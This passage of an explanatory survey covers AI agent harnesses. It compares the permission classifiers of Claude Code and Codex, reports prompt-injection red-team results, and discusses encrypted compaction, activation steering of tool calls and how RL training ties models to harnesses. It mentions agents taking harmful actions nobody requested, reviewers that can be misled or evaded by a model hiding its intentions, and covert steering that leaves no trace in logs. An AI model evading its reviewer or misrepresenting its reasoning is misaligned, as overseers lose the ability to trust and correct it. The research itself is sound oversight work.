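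- The comparison includes no harmless commands, so it doesn't show which reviewer raises more false alarms.
- Anthropic designed the study and sells the product.

The study therefore gives much stronger support for replacing habitual approval with the classifier than for replacing careful review with it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

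Anthropic's other evidence is weaker or concerns a different question. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, a safety organization, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Apollo had already shown to Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never had access to.

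Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks turned off. The same evaluation is more informative about the reviewer in Codex, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access removes.

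### The reviewer in Codex

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) explains that auto-review considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox or other approved limits. In its illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and received no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

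The reviewer is a separate Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in April. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough. It therefore doesn't apply one fixed risk limit to every request.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more of the conversation than Anthropic's classifier, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Its input includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. The reviewer's policy is public in the Codex repository, and companies can replace part of it. Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's computer by default.

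| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that receive no model review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, narrow user-approved rules | Anything the sandbox and settings already allow |
| Input beyond the user's messages and tool calls | Facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it has unsaved changes in Git | Visible agent messages, tool results, occasional lookups |
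| Readable policy | Editable parts, with defaults on request | Full text in the public repository |
| Reason for a decision | None when the first stage allows an action | A written rationale |

The rationale makes Codex's decisions easier to review afterwards, although it may not reflect the computation that produced them. If a user overrules a denial, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still deny the retry.

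Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial actions that exceeded the user's request and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2% when it includes deletions and tampering with data, but they considered many of those misses too minor to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This measures how rarely it interrupts people, but agreement wouldn't show good judgment if users had approved some requests without reading them. These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's because the test sets differ.

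OpenAI's testers also found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Three kinds of memory

Compaction is also a control decision, because information it removes can't affect the next step unless something restores it. Rombaut found seven compaction strategies in 13 open-source agents. What an outsider can inspect depends on the form of the agent's stored history.

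Suppose a programmer tells an agent to leave the test file alone, and the agent later reads in the project's README that another program overwrites the configuration file. Both matter for the next edit, and the agent's history is about to be compacted.

*A readable summary.* In early versions of Codex, as Bolin describes, the user typed a command, the model summarized the conversation, and the summary became the new input. The programmer could open the summary and check for both facts. If one was missing, the programmer could not tell from the text why the model had left it out.

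The programmer can detect a bad selection by finding the README in the session log of Anthropic's Managed Agents and comparing it with the shorter context. The harness can also repair the selection by restoring the missing passage from the log.

Codex now uses a service on OpenAI's servers that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. OpenAI's documentation describes this item as opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable". According to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while the encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The instruction about the test file would therefore survive in readable form. The warning from the README came from a tool result, so the programmer couldn't tell whether it had survived. OpenAI's *Compaction* adds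 that the new list can include other items from the old one.

The encryption also lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning when customers do not allow OpenAI to store their data. According to Bolin, Codex keeps the encrypted items for these customers and sends them back with each request, while OpenAI stores only the key. The customers therefore hold a record of their own agent's work but cannot read it.

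### Hidden by choice or hidden because it was learned

Encryption and training both make a component hard to inspect, but a vendor can remove only the difficulty caused by encryption. One can tell the two cases apart by asking whether an outsider would still find the component hard to inspect if the vendor published everything.

| What is hidden | What publication would change |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's source code, which Rombaut could not study | Outsiders could read the rules written as code |
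| Codex's encrypted reasoning | Outsiders could read the reasoning messages, though these may not reflect the real cause of an action |
| Codex's compaction item | Unclear, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the decrypted content is text |
| The reason a summary omitted a fact | Little; the prompt would be readable, but not the selection rule |
| The reason a classifier allowed a command | Little; outsiders could experiment on the weights but not read a rule from them |

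The compaction item may belong in both groups. Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. If the item is a summary in words, OpenAI could make it readable by decrypting it, but if it is a set of numbers from inside the model, the programmer would learn nothing from the decrypted version.

Much of the secrecy in commercial agents is therefore a policy that a regulator or a large customer could ask a vendor to change. Publishing a learned component's weights would still be useful, because it would let outsiders run experiments they can't run now.

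### Testing from outside

An outsider without access to the weights can still vary the input to a learned component and record its decisions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with models that check permissions, presenting the same operation with four different kinds of authorization. A checker that reacts only to dangerous-looking commands would give the same answer each time. In one part of the study, Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in 4 of 24 linked pairs, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. Both are general models from the same family, so a buyer who knew only the family and the policy text could not have predicted the difference.

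Outsiders can also test which model is making the choices. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model a neutral request and several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. Model families tend to choose different tools, probably because of their training. The test uses 20 such sets of tools, shuffles the order within each set and keeps the descriptions similar in length. It requires only the name of the chosen tool, so a customer could use it to look for signs that a provider had switched to another model family.

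Permission checks are especially easy to compare between versions. A company can save the inputs to thousands of past decisions, run a new classifier on them and examine every case in which the answer changed, without executing any actions. An orchestrator is harder to compare because a different first delegation produces different results, and the two runs increasingly diverge. The company would have to repeat whole tasks many times and compare averages.

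### Reading a tool choice before the call

With access to a model's weights, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers that it computes while processing a prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used them to predict and change a model's choice of tool before it output the call. Their method takes a few example requests for each tool and records the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt. The average for tool $i$ is its tool vector $\bar{h}_i$. To predict the tool for a new request, they find the tool vector closest to the new hidden state $h$. To change the choice from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add part of the difference between the two vectors:

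$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

They tried this on all 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 tools. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the change produced a call to the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs. Without it, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs, and random changes of the same size worked in at most three pairs.

The prediction alone would be weaker evidence, because a separate program that received only the text of the request identified the right tool about as well. So the hidden state might simply reflect the topic. Changing the state and observing a different call shows that the state affects the choice, but the added numbers might only have made the tool's name more likely as the next word. This seems to be most of the effect at the last layer of the network. In the middle layers of three models, however, 92–100% of the successful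 switches remained after Wu and colleagues removed the part of the change that pointed towards the tools' names.

The method never managed to switch between close equivalents such as `send_email` and `send_message`. With a set of real web services, it usually reached the right subject area but found the exact service only about a third of the time. The main experiments used single requests, whereas an agent makes many calls in a row. When the researchers replaced the model's choices with their predictions in 20 airline tasks, the success rate changed by −30 to +5 percentage points, depending on the model.

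Tool vectors can also help predict errors, because the model was more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request was almost equally close to two vectors. In four models, a wrong call received a higher risk score than a correct one 61–78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the researchers did not propose a threshold for stopping calls.

Other studies predict whether a model needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without one. A simple classifier trained on hidden states separated necessary from unnecessary cases with a score of 0.89–0.96 in six models (0.5 is chance). *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds that hidden states also predict whether the model will call a tool, which it may not do even when it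 needs one.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, wanted a warning that an auditor could examine. They broke the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B into a larger set of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of content, and trained classifiers on those features to predict whether the model needs a tool and how risky its next action is. A classifier trained directly on the activations predicted better, but its warnings were harder to trace to anything specific. When they set the most important features to zero, the feature-based classifier's prediction changed. This shows which features the classifier relied on, but Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that it does not show what causes the model to call a tool.

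These methods don't always carry over to new tools. On an artificial benchmark in *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026), a trained classifier predicted wrong tool choices better than a measure of the model's attention did, but its advantage shrank on real tool descriptions. A company using such a classifier to monitor an agent would have to test it on that agent's own tools.

Access to activations also creates a new problem for logs. Wu and colleagues warn that an operator with this access could redirect a tool call without leaving any sign in the model's response. The trace would contain an ordinary call, so even with the full prompt and the harness's source code, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model had chosen the tool unaided.

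Wu and colleagues' experiments included Qwen3-8B, the model that Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned as an orchestrator. Anyone with the fine-tuned weights could test whether the orchestrator's activations reveal which model or tools it is about to assign. Only the companies behind Claude Code and Codex could run such a test on those products' permission checks, because outsiders do not have the weights of the Claude and GPT-5.4 models that make the decisions.

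## Can the model be swapped once it has been trained with a harness?

In the LAMaS system, training fitted the stopping controller to one orchestrator. Post-training inside a harness can also fit an agent's main model to that harness's tool names, hints and stopping rules. A developer can still connect the model to another harness, but it may perform much worse there.

### How training fits a model to a harness

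In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times in a harness. A grader gives attempt $i$ a reward $R_i$, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. A widely used method called GRPO (group-relative policy optimization) then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises $\pi_m(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of each response in attempt $i$ given its context, if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. The harness builds every context $c_t$, and rewards from other harnesses don't enter the calculation.

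If a model repairs auth.ts after calling a tool named `read_file`, GRPO gives the same credit to every token in the attempt, so it reinforces the tool's name along with the decision to look at the file. When the tool schema is the same in every training prompt, a model that has memorized the name scores as well as one that reads the schema each time. The two models perform differently only when a developer renames the tool.

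The same applies to hints and stopping rules. A model trained without a list of useful tools isn't trained to use such a list. A model trained in Claude Code learns to finish with a plain sentence and no tool call, which mini-swe-agent can treat as a format error.

### Household tasks in three harnesses

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested these effects in June with ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. They turned the game's commands into 13 tools and trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,553 tasks. Another 274 tasks served as the test. They trained each model separately in three harnesses:

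- The *sparse* harness gives a one-line description of each tool, such as "Move to a receptacle", and reports the task, the agent's location and its latest observation.
- The *intermediate* harness adds a list of the tools that would work at the current step.
- The *rich* harness also explains when each tool works and what it is for, and reports what the agent is carrying.

The list of working tools comes from the game's simulator, and a harness for repairing software could rarely provide such a list. Most earlier ALFWorld studies gave agents even more help by listing every possible call at every step, so their high scores also reflect the model and harness together.

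Kim and colleagues trained agents with GRPO and with GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual steps starting from the same situation. They then moved agents trained in the sparse harness to the rich one. The table shows the share of test tasks solved.

| Model and method | Sparse throughout | Rich added after training | Rich throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0% | 59.6% | 69.7% |
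| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6% | 67.6% | 82.1% |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6% | 55.4% | 77.9% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |

Agents that got the rich harness only after training scored 4.7 to 22.5 percentage points lower than agents that had it throughout. For the intermediate harness, the difference was 3.4 to 20.7 points.

Some of this loss may not come from the model fitting its harness, because an agent with better hints succeeds more often during training and so has more successes to learn from. Comparing the model before and after training gives better evidence of fitting. Switching from the sparse to the rich harness raised the untrained 7B model's score from 7.4% to 29.0%. After GRPO training in the sparse harness, the same switch made no difference, even though the agent still had plenty of room to improve.

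For example, to examine an object under a lamp, the agent must turn on the lamp while holding the object, and the rich harness includes this instruction in its description of the `Use` tool. The untrained 7B model solved about 18% of these tasks. After GRPO training in the sparse harness, it solved none, with or without the description in its context. This task type alone accounts for almost 10 of the 22.5 points.

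More training can partly repair the mismatch. Kim and colleagues continued training the 3B model, which had been trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness, in the rich one, using 20% of the original training budget. Its score rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, about halfway to that of the agent trained in the rich harness from the start. With the intermediate harness, it rose only from 69.3% to 71.5%, compared with 83.2%.

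### New names for the same actions

Kim and colleagues also changed the tool schema after training. One new version renamed the tools and their arguments. The other also merged the 13 tools into five, each with an argument that selects the action. To move to drawer 1, the agent has to output one of these calls:

| Schema | Call |
|---|---|
| Original (v1.0) | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed (v1.1) | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
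| Regrouped (v2.0) | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The prompt always described the current tools, so an agent that read it had the right names. The game was also the same, and only the way to express an action had changed. These are the results for the 7B model, which trained only with the original schema:

| Training | Harness | Original | Renamed | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
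| None | Sparse | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| None | Intermediate | 16.1% | 30.3% | 26.6% |
| None | Rich | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GRPO | Intermediate | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| GiGPO | Intermediate | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

The untrained model did better with the regrouped schema than with the original in all three harnesses, so the regrouped schema isn't harder in itself. But after GRPO training in the sparse harness, the model scored 2.7% with it, down from 13.5% before training. Training had taught the model to play the game but weakened its ability to use an unfamiliar set of tools.

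With the regrouped tools, 81.2% of the calls from the GiGPO agent trained in the sparse harness had an invalid format. For instance, the agent output `GoTo("countertop 1")`, although no schema had a tool called `GoTo`, so it wasn't just repeating a memorized call. It seems to have kept a general idea of what a call should look like and filled in a plausible name without checking the list of tools in its prompt.

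The agent trained in the rich harness formatted 95.7% of its calls correctly. But the game rejected about a third of those calls because the action was impossible at that moment, and the agent's success rate fell by 17.3 points.

Richer hints usually made the agents more robust, but with GRPO, the 7B agent trained in the intermediate harness handled the regrouped tools better than the one trained in the rich harness. Renaming did little harm to the 7B agents, but the 3B agent trained with GRPO in the sparse harness fell from 56.0% to 19.7%. Kim and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where an agent trained with GiGPO in a sparse harness dropped from 54.7% to 33.5% after a schema change. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the size of these losses may not carry over to frontier models.

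### A terminal agent in another harness

A schema change leaves most of a harness as it was, but *CoTrace* (October 2026) includes tests in which the whole harness changed. Its system alternates between improving a harness and training Qwen3.5-9B on tasks in a computer terminal. A new harness or model replaces the current one if it solves more of 102 check tasks. One version of the system trained the model to imitate successful runs, and the number of solved tasks rose from 78 to 88. Model updates contributed six of the 10 additional tasks. Another version used reinforcement learning and rose from 78 to 90, with model updates contributing seven of the 12 additional tasks.

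These gains almost disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a different set of 89 terminal tasks, when the models ran in the harness the search had started from. The original model solved 18.7 tasks on average, the imitation model 18.3, and the reinforcement-learning model about one more than the original. *CoTrace* attributes this loss to the combination of a foreign harness and new tasks. The new tasks may have mattered more than the harness, because on the check tasks the first update to the imitation model increased the number of tasks solved by four in both the starting harness and an improved one.

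A more informative test used 300 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Each model ran with the same weights on the same tasks, first in mini-swe-agent and then in a harness from the *CoTrace* system.

| Model | mini-swe-agent: solved | mini-swe-agent: no patch | CoTrace harness: solved | CoTrace harness: no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.7% | 108 | 37.3% | 59 |
| Imitation | 24.7% | 155 | 35.0% | 64 |
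| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 84 | 41.0% | 36 |

In mini-swe-agent, the model scored 10 points lower after imitation training. When it submitted a patch, it solved the task 51.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the original model. Its ability to repair code had therefore changed little, but it failed to submit a patch more often. Wrongly formatted responses ended about as many runs as before (57, compared with 55), but the other runs without a patch rose from 53 to 98. Most of these probably reached a limit on steps or length.

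The reinforcement-learning model had only 15 runs that ended in format failures. Its training prompt required a written thought followed by exactly one command, and mini-swe-agent requires nearly the same. This similarity may be why it did better there. Still, it solved only six more tasks than the original model in mini-swe-agent, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.52$). The study ran each version of the system once.

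### Training in one harness or several

To train a model in a commercial harness, researchers need a record of what the harness sends to the model. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) gets this record with a proxy, a program between the harness and the model that passes on each request and stores it with the response. The training software can then use those records regardless of how the harness works internally.

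Two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking were trained with the same methods on the same everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating a support ticket. One was trained only in ZeroClaw, and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table gives their success rates on ClawEval, a benchmark of similar tasks.

| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
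| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training only in ZeroClaw helped a little in the two unfamiliar harnesses, OpenClaw and Codex. The gain was about a third of what training in all three produced in OpenClaw, and less than a quarter in Codex. Training in all three gave the best result even in ZeroClaw. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of tool calls and control flows.

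The harnesses also presented the benchmark's tools differently. ZeroClaw could offer them directly, while OpenClaw and Codex described them in instruction files. A model that had learned to call a listed email tool would therefore have had to reach the same email service differently in Codex. This difference could explain some of the weak transfer, but the study did not test it separately.

### Many small harnesses

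Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes a much larger attempt to keep a model from becoming dependent on one harness. Its two models have 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters, and each reinforcement learning step used about 25,000 attempts at tasks.

For training, Xiaomi built small harnesses around the same minimal loop, with interchangeable system prompts, tools and methods of managing context. It decided against training in several commercial harnesses because their prompts contain many rules that the reward doesn't measure, so a model can learn to ignore those rules. The parts of commercial harnesses are also so closely connected that researchers can't easily vary one at a time.

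Xiaomi tested a model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, using four of the model's training harnesses and three that had been kept out of reinforcement learning (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent). Its average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66% during training, and the gap between the two groups of harnesses narrowed.

This is the strongest evidence that a model can improve in harnesses it did not train in. It doesn't show that the variety of training harnesses caused the improvement, because the published curves follow one model over time without comparing it to one trained in a single harness. The three harnesses may also have been less new to the model than they appear. Its earlier training included many recorded agent runs, and its starting score of 50% means it could already operate a harness fairly well.

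### Using other harnesses only after failure

In November, *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reported a more selective method. It exploits a weakness in GRPO. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are equal, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

The researchers first made variants of one base harness, each designed to fix a different kind of failure. During training, the model attempted each task eight times in the base harness. If all eight attempts failed, several language models voted on which variants to try, and the model being trained made one new attempt in each of eight variants. Training then used these attempts in place of the failed ones. After training, the researchers tested the model in the base harness alone. The table gives the average success rates of Qwen3.5-4B on tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), software repair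 (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench).

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| GRPO in the base harness | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| The same, with extra attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Fixed mixture with Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Fixed mixture with four variants | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Harness-S | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

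The extra attempts in the base harness rule out the explanation that Harness-S simply gave the model more chances. The model seems to have learned skills in the variants that it could still use without them. In one training run, for example, a variant helped it reset the password of a simulated Venmo account with a code from an email. Later, in the base harness, it did the same for an Amazon account, while the model trained with GRPO alone requested the code but never changed the password. The model trained with Harness-S also more often looked up a tool's schema before first using the tool, which should help when tools change. It did this in 67.6% of AppWorld runs, compared with 38.2% after GRPO alone.

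Zhang and colleagues then moved the 4B model to Claude Code and OpenClaw without further training. On AppWorld and SWE-Gym, it did better in both harnesses than the other trained models, including one that had trained partly in Claude Code, but worse than in its base harness. The two fixed mixtures did worse than ordinary GRPO on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that variety alone is not a remedy.

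### Moving the harness to another model

A developer can also keep the harness and change the model. The methods HarnessCompass and MemoHarness each tune a harness on one model, and the tuned harnesses also improved other models. *CoTrace* provides a small example. One harness it found while working with a trained model raised the number of solved tasks from 82 to 86 for that model and from 78 to 82 for the original model.

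The edits that *CoTrace* kept suggest why a harness can help more than one model. About half of them interrupt loops and repeated commands. Most of the others make the agent watch its budget, check its work or deal with missing software. Many models have these problems, so an edit that helps one model may well help another.

A harness that makes up for a model's weakness becomes less useful once the model no longer has that weakness. In the Harness-S study, choosing a suitable harness variant for each AppWorld task raised the average success rate by 13.5 points over the base harness before the model was trained, but by only 4.6 points afterward. Some variants that had helped the untrained model made the trained one perform worse.

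Developers can predict this kind of mismatch more easily because the harness is readable code. If a rule interrupts the agent after three identical commands, for example, a developer can check how often the new model repeats commands. However, a developer can find a habit in the model's weights only by testing.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies describe their results in very different terms, but some of the numbers are close. The table compares each model before and after the training studied, under conditions that differ from those used in that training.

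| Study | Training harness | Test condition | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 7B with GRPO | One sparse harness | Regrouped tools | −10.8 points |
| CoTrace, imitation | One harness, revised over time | mini-swe-agent | −10.0 points |
| CoTrace, reinforcement learning | One harness, revised over time | mini-swe-agent | +2.0 points |
| Yu and colleagues | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | +3.3 points |
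| Yu and colleagues | ZeroClaw | Codex | +4.6 points |
| Xiaomi | Many small harnesses | Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent | About +16 points |

The benchmarks differ too much to rank the results exactly, but *CoTrace* treats a gain of 2.0 points as evidence that skills stay tied to a harness, while Yu and colleagues treat a gain of 3.3 points as evidence that skills transfer. Both interpretations are defensible because *CoTrace* compares the gain with what the model achieved in its own harness, whereas Yu and colleagues compare it with zero.

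The larger differences need another explanation, and the best-supported one is the number of training harnesses. Yu and colleagues changed only this number and found a large effect in Codex. The explanation also fits how GRPO works, because a model trained with several sets of tools can't succeed by memorizing one. But when they trained with more harnesses, these included the test harnesses, so the comparison shows the value of training in Codex more directly than the value of variety for unseen harnesses. The fixed mixtures in Harness-S didn't help reliably, perhaps because they used many attempts in other harnesses on tasks that the model could already learn from in the base harness.

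The training method may also matter. In *CoTrace*, imitation hurt performance in mini-swe-agent much more than reinforcement learning did. A model that imitates successful runs copies everything in them, including habits that didn't contribute to the success. But the two versions used different amounts of computation and different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

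Larger models may also be better at following a new schema. Xiaomi's models are by far the largest here, but they also had the most training and the most varied harnesses. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for their 7B model over the 3B one.

### What a successful swap shows

When a model performs well in a harness it did not train in, at least some of its skill doesn't depend on the harness it trained in. In Parnas's terms, the developer has replaced one part without having to rewrite the other. Xiaomi's results suggest that training can preserve this kind of separateness, but they apply only to the harnesses and tasks tested, and a different harness could give a different result.

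The old harness may still affect a model that performs well in a new one. Yu and colleagues' ZeroClaw-trained model improved in Codex, but comparison with a second model showed that training in Codex as well could have added another 15.7 points. Without that comparison, a buyer might have called the transfer a success. Correctly formatted calls don't guarantee a successful swap either. Kim and colleagues' agent, trained in the rich harness, lost 17 points even though nearly all its calls were valid.

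A swap can also succeed because the harness changes with the model, as when Aider uses a different edit format for a different model. A developer could go further and add code that translates the old tool names a model uses into the new ones. The agent would then work, but the model would depend on the old names as much as before.

Agents with similar scores can behave differently, as the comparison of six tool setups showed. A developer who has to understand the agent, not just run it, would need to retest its habits in the new harness, such as how often it asks for permission or checks its work.

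One quick test is to rename the tools, update their descriptions and change nothing else. If the score falls, the model depends on names that make no difference to the code. If the score holds, the model may still depend on other features of the harness, such as how the tools are grouped. The 7B agent that Kim and colleagues trained with GRPO in the sparse harness lost only 1.3 points when they renamed its tools, but it failed almost every task when they regrouped the tools.

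## Can control logic stay outside the model as models improve?

Training can fit a model to a harness, and it can also make parts of the harness unnecessary. Once a model has learned to plan its own work, a developer can delete the code that made it plan. The agent may then work better, but outsiders have less code to read. People concerned with AI safety were already debating this trade-off in 2023, when language-model agents still worked poorly.

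### Transparency by construction

One argument from that year is that an agent is much easier to oversee if its agency comes from the harness. The starting point is a model that has learned only to continue text and isn't itself an agent. A system built on this model can come to pursue a goal in three ways. The model may be imitating a person from its training text. Further training may have rewarded success at a task and so selected for goal-seeking. Or developers may have built goal-seeking into the harness by writing down a goal, asking the model for a plan, and turning each step into a new prompt.

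When goal-seeking is built into the harness, the goal, the plan and any criticism of the plan are text passed between model calls. An overseer can read all of it and redirect the agent by editing the goal. When goal-seeking comes from training, nobody has written the goal down, and the developers may know only that the system scores well. The computation inside each call stays hidden either way, but on this argument that is a smaller worry because a single call may do little that resembles pursuing a goal.

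The conclusion depends on several premises:

- The important planning happens in the text between calls.
- The text means what it appears to mean, and it affects what the agent does.
- Nobody has optimized the harness so hard on a narrow set of tasks that its messages work for reasons a reader wouldn't recognize.
- People, or software they trust, can get through the volume of text.
- Such agents perform well enough that developers will choose them, or developers will accept some loss.

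The argument assumes that the text means what it appears to mean, and current agents challenge this assumption more than any other. One caveat in the argument is that a model with goals from training could have a reason to misrepresent its thoughts. Under the argument, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) is therefore acceptable for local qualities such as truthful answers, but not for success at whole tasks. However, post-training for agents now mostly targets success at whole tasks, using methods such as GRPO that reward the outcome of a whole attempt. A readable harness around a model trained this way doesn't provide the transparency claimed in the argument.

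A critic objected that fine-tuning and external structure aren't cleanly separate. Developers also connect models to databases, and they fine-tune models for purposes as different as keeping up a persona and suggesting steps in a mathematical proof. If a proof checker verifies the finished proof, it hardly matters whether anyone can read the model that suggested the steps. The critic is right about fine-tuning in general, although the original argument concerned only fine-tuning that creates goal-seeking. The proof example also shows that a reliable check can replace reading the model. Tests partly provide such a check for the repair of auth.ts, but no comparable check can determine whether an agent should have emailed a supplier.

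### A disagreement about end-to-end training

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) led to a sharper exchange. It describes agents as made of parts that solve tasks people can understand, connected by interfaces that people can also understand. This design could let developers reach a given level of usefulness with weaker models, which the author considers less likely to deceive anyone.

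A commenter replied that this described only one kind of agent, which hadn't been successful. The commenter said that splitting tasks into readable pieces had barely improved on a good prompt, and that AutoGPT, an early agent that worked this way, didn't really work. They expected laboratories to train agents end to end by rewarding final results in complicated environments. As a result, they expected more planning to happen inside the model and its written reasoning to become less faithful.

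The post's author predicted that written reasoning and tool use would increasingly outperform immediate answers. The author also expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to performance, and models trained that way to still use steps and tools that at least looked understandable. The author gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks, with each part seeing only some of the context, would help about as much as written reasoning. Another participant cited Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent whose developers had removed parts of its harness and shown that those parts mattered. This participant expected many abilities to come from harnesses before they came from training, because training is expensive.

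The commenter was closer to the truth about training, since reinforcement learning on whole tasks is now common and Xiaomi's gains in unfamiliar harnesses were more than marginal. But Codex still acts through ordinary shell commands and named tools, so the post's author was closer about the form an agent's actions take.

However, an understandable form doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The essay *superhuman articulacy as an llm safety target* argues that current models communicate badly relative to their abilities as agents, for example when they answer questions about their own coding sessions. It distinguishes the ability to write precisely from the tendency to report accurately. An agent that lacks either can produce a readable log that still misleads the reader.

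### The case for putting control in the weights

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, make a detailed case for moving control into the model. They contrast two designs. In a pipeline, handwritten logic constrains what the model's policy $\pi_\theta$ can do, where $\theta$ stands for the weights:

$$a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$$

In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is the model's policy:

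$$\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$$

Their main reason is that writing out how to do a long task is very expensive and often infeasible. To teach a model by imitation, people would have to write complete examples of tasks such as researching a report, including every search and decision. Reinforcement learning needs only the task and a way to score the result, and the model may find strategies that no person would have written down. A fixed procedure also tends to fail in situations that its designer didn't foresee.

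According to Sang and colleagues, three capabilities have already begun to move into the weights:

- *Planning*: Early systems called a separate planning program or prompted the model to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to plan through reinforcement learning, and for R1, rewards for correct outcomes were enough.
- *Tool use*: Earlier harnesses imposed a cycle of thought, action and observation. OpenAI's o3 learned when to call which tool as part of its reasoning.
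- *Memory*: This move is less advanced. In MemAct, the model learns to manage its own context by calling a tool. MemoryLLM stores memories as numbers inside the model and updates them as it runs.

Sang and colleagues see learned methods replacing manual design throughout the history of AI. Statistical learning replaced rules written by experts, and learned features replaced handmade image filters. Each time, manual design scaled badly while data and computing power grew. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the flaws of any particular harness. If it is right, improving a handwritten planner only delays the move of control logic into the model.

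A historical pattern doesn't show how soon the change will happen, though. Sang and colleagues expect the transition to last from 2025 to 2027, and they acknowledge that many practitioners still describe working agents as 90% engineering. Their second equation also overstates the change. The choice of the next step moves into the weights, but a model-native agent still needs software to build its context, execute its calls and end the run.

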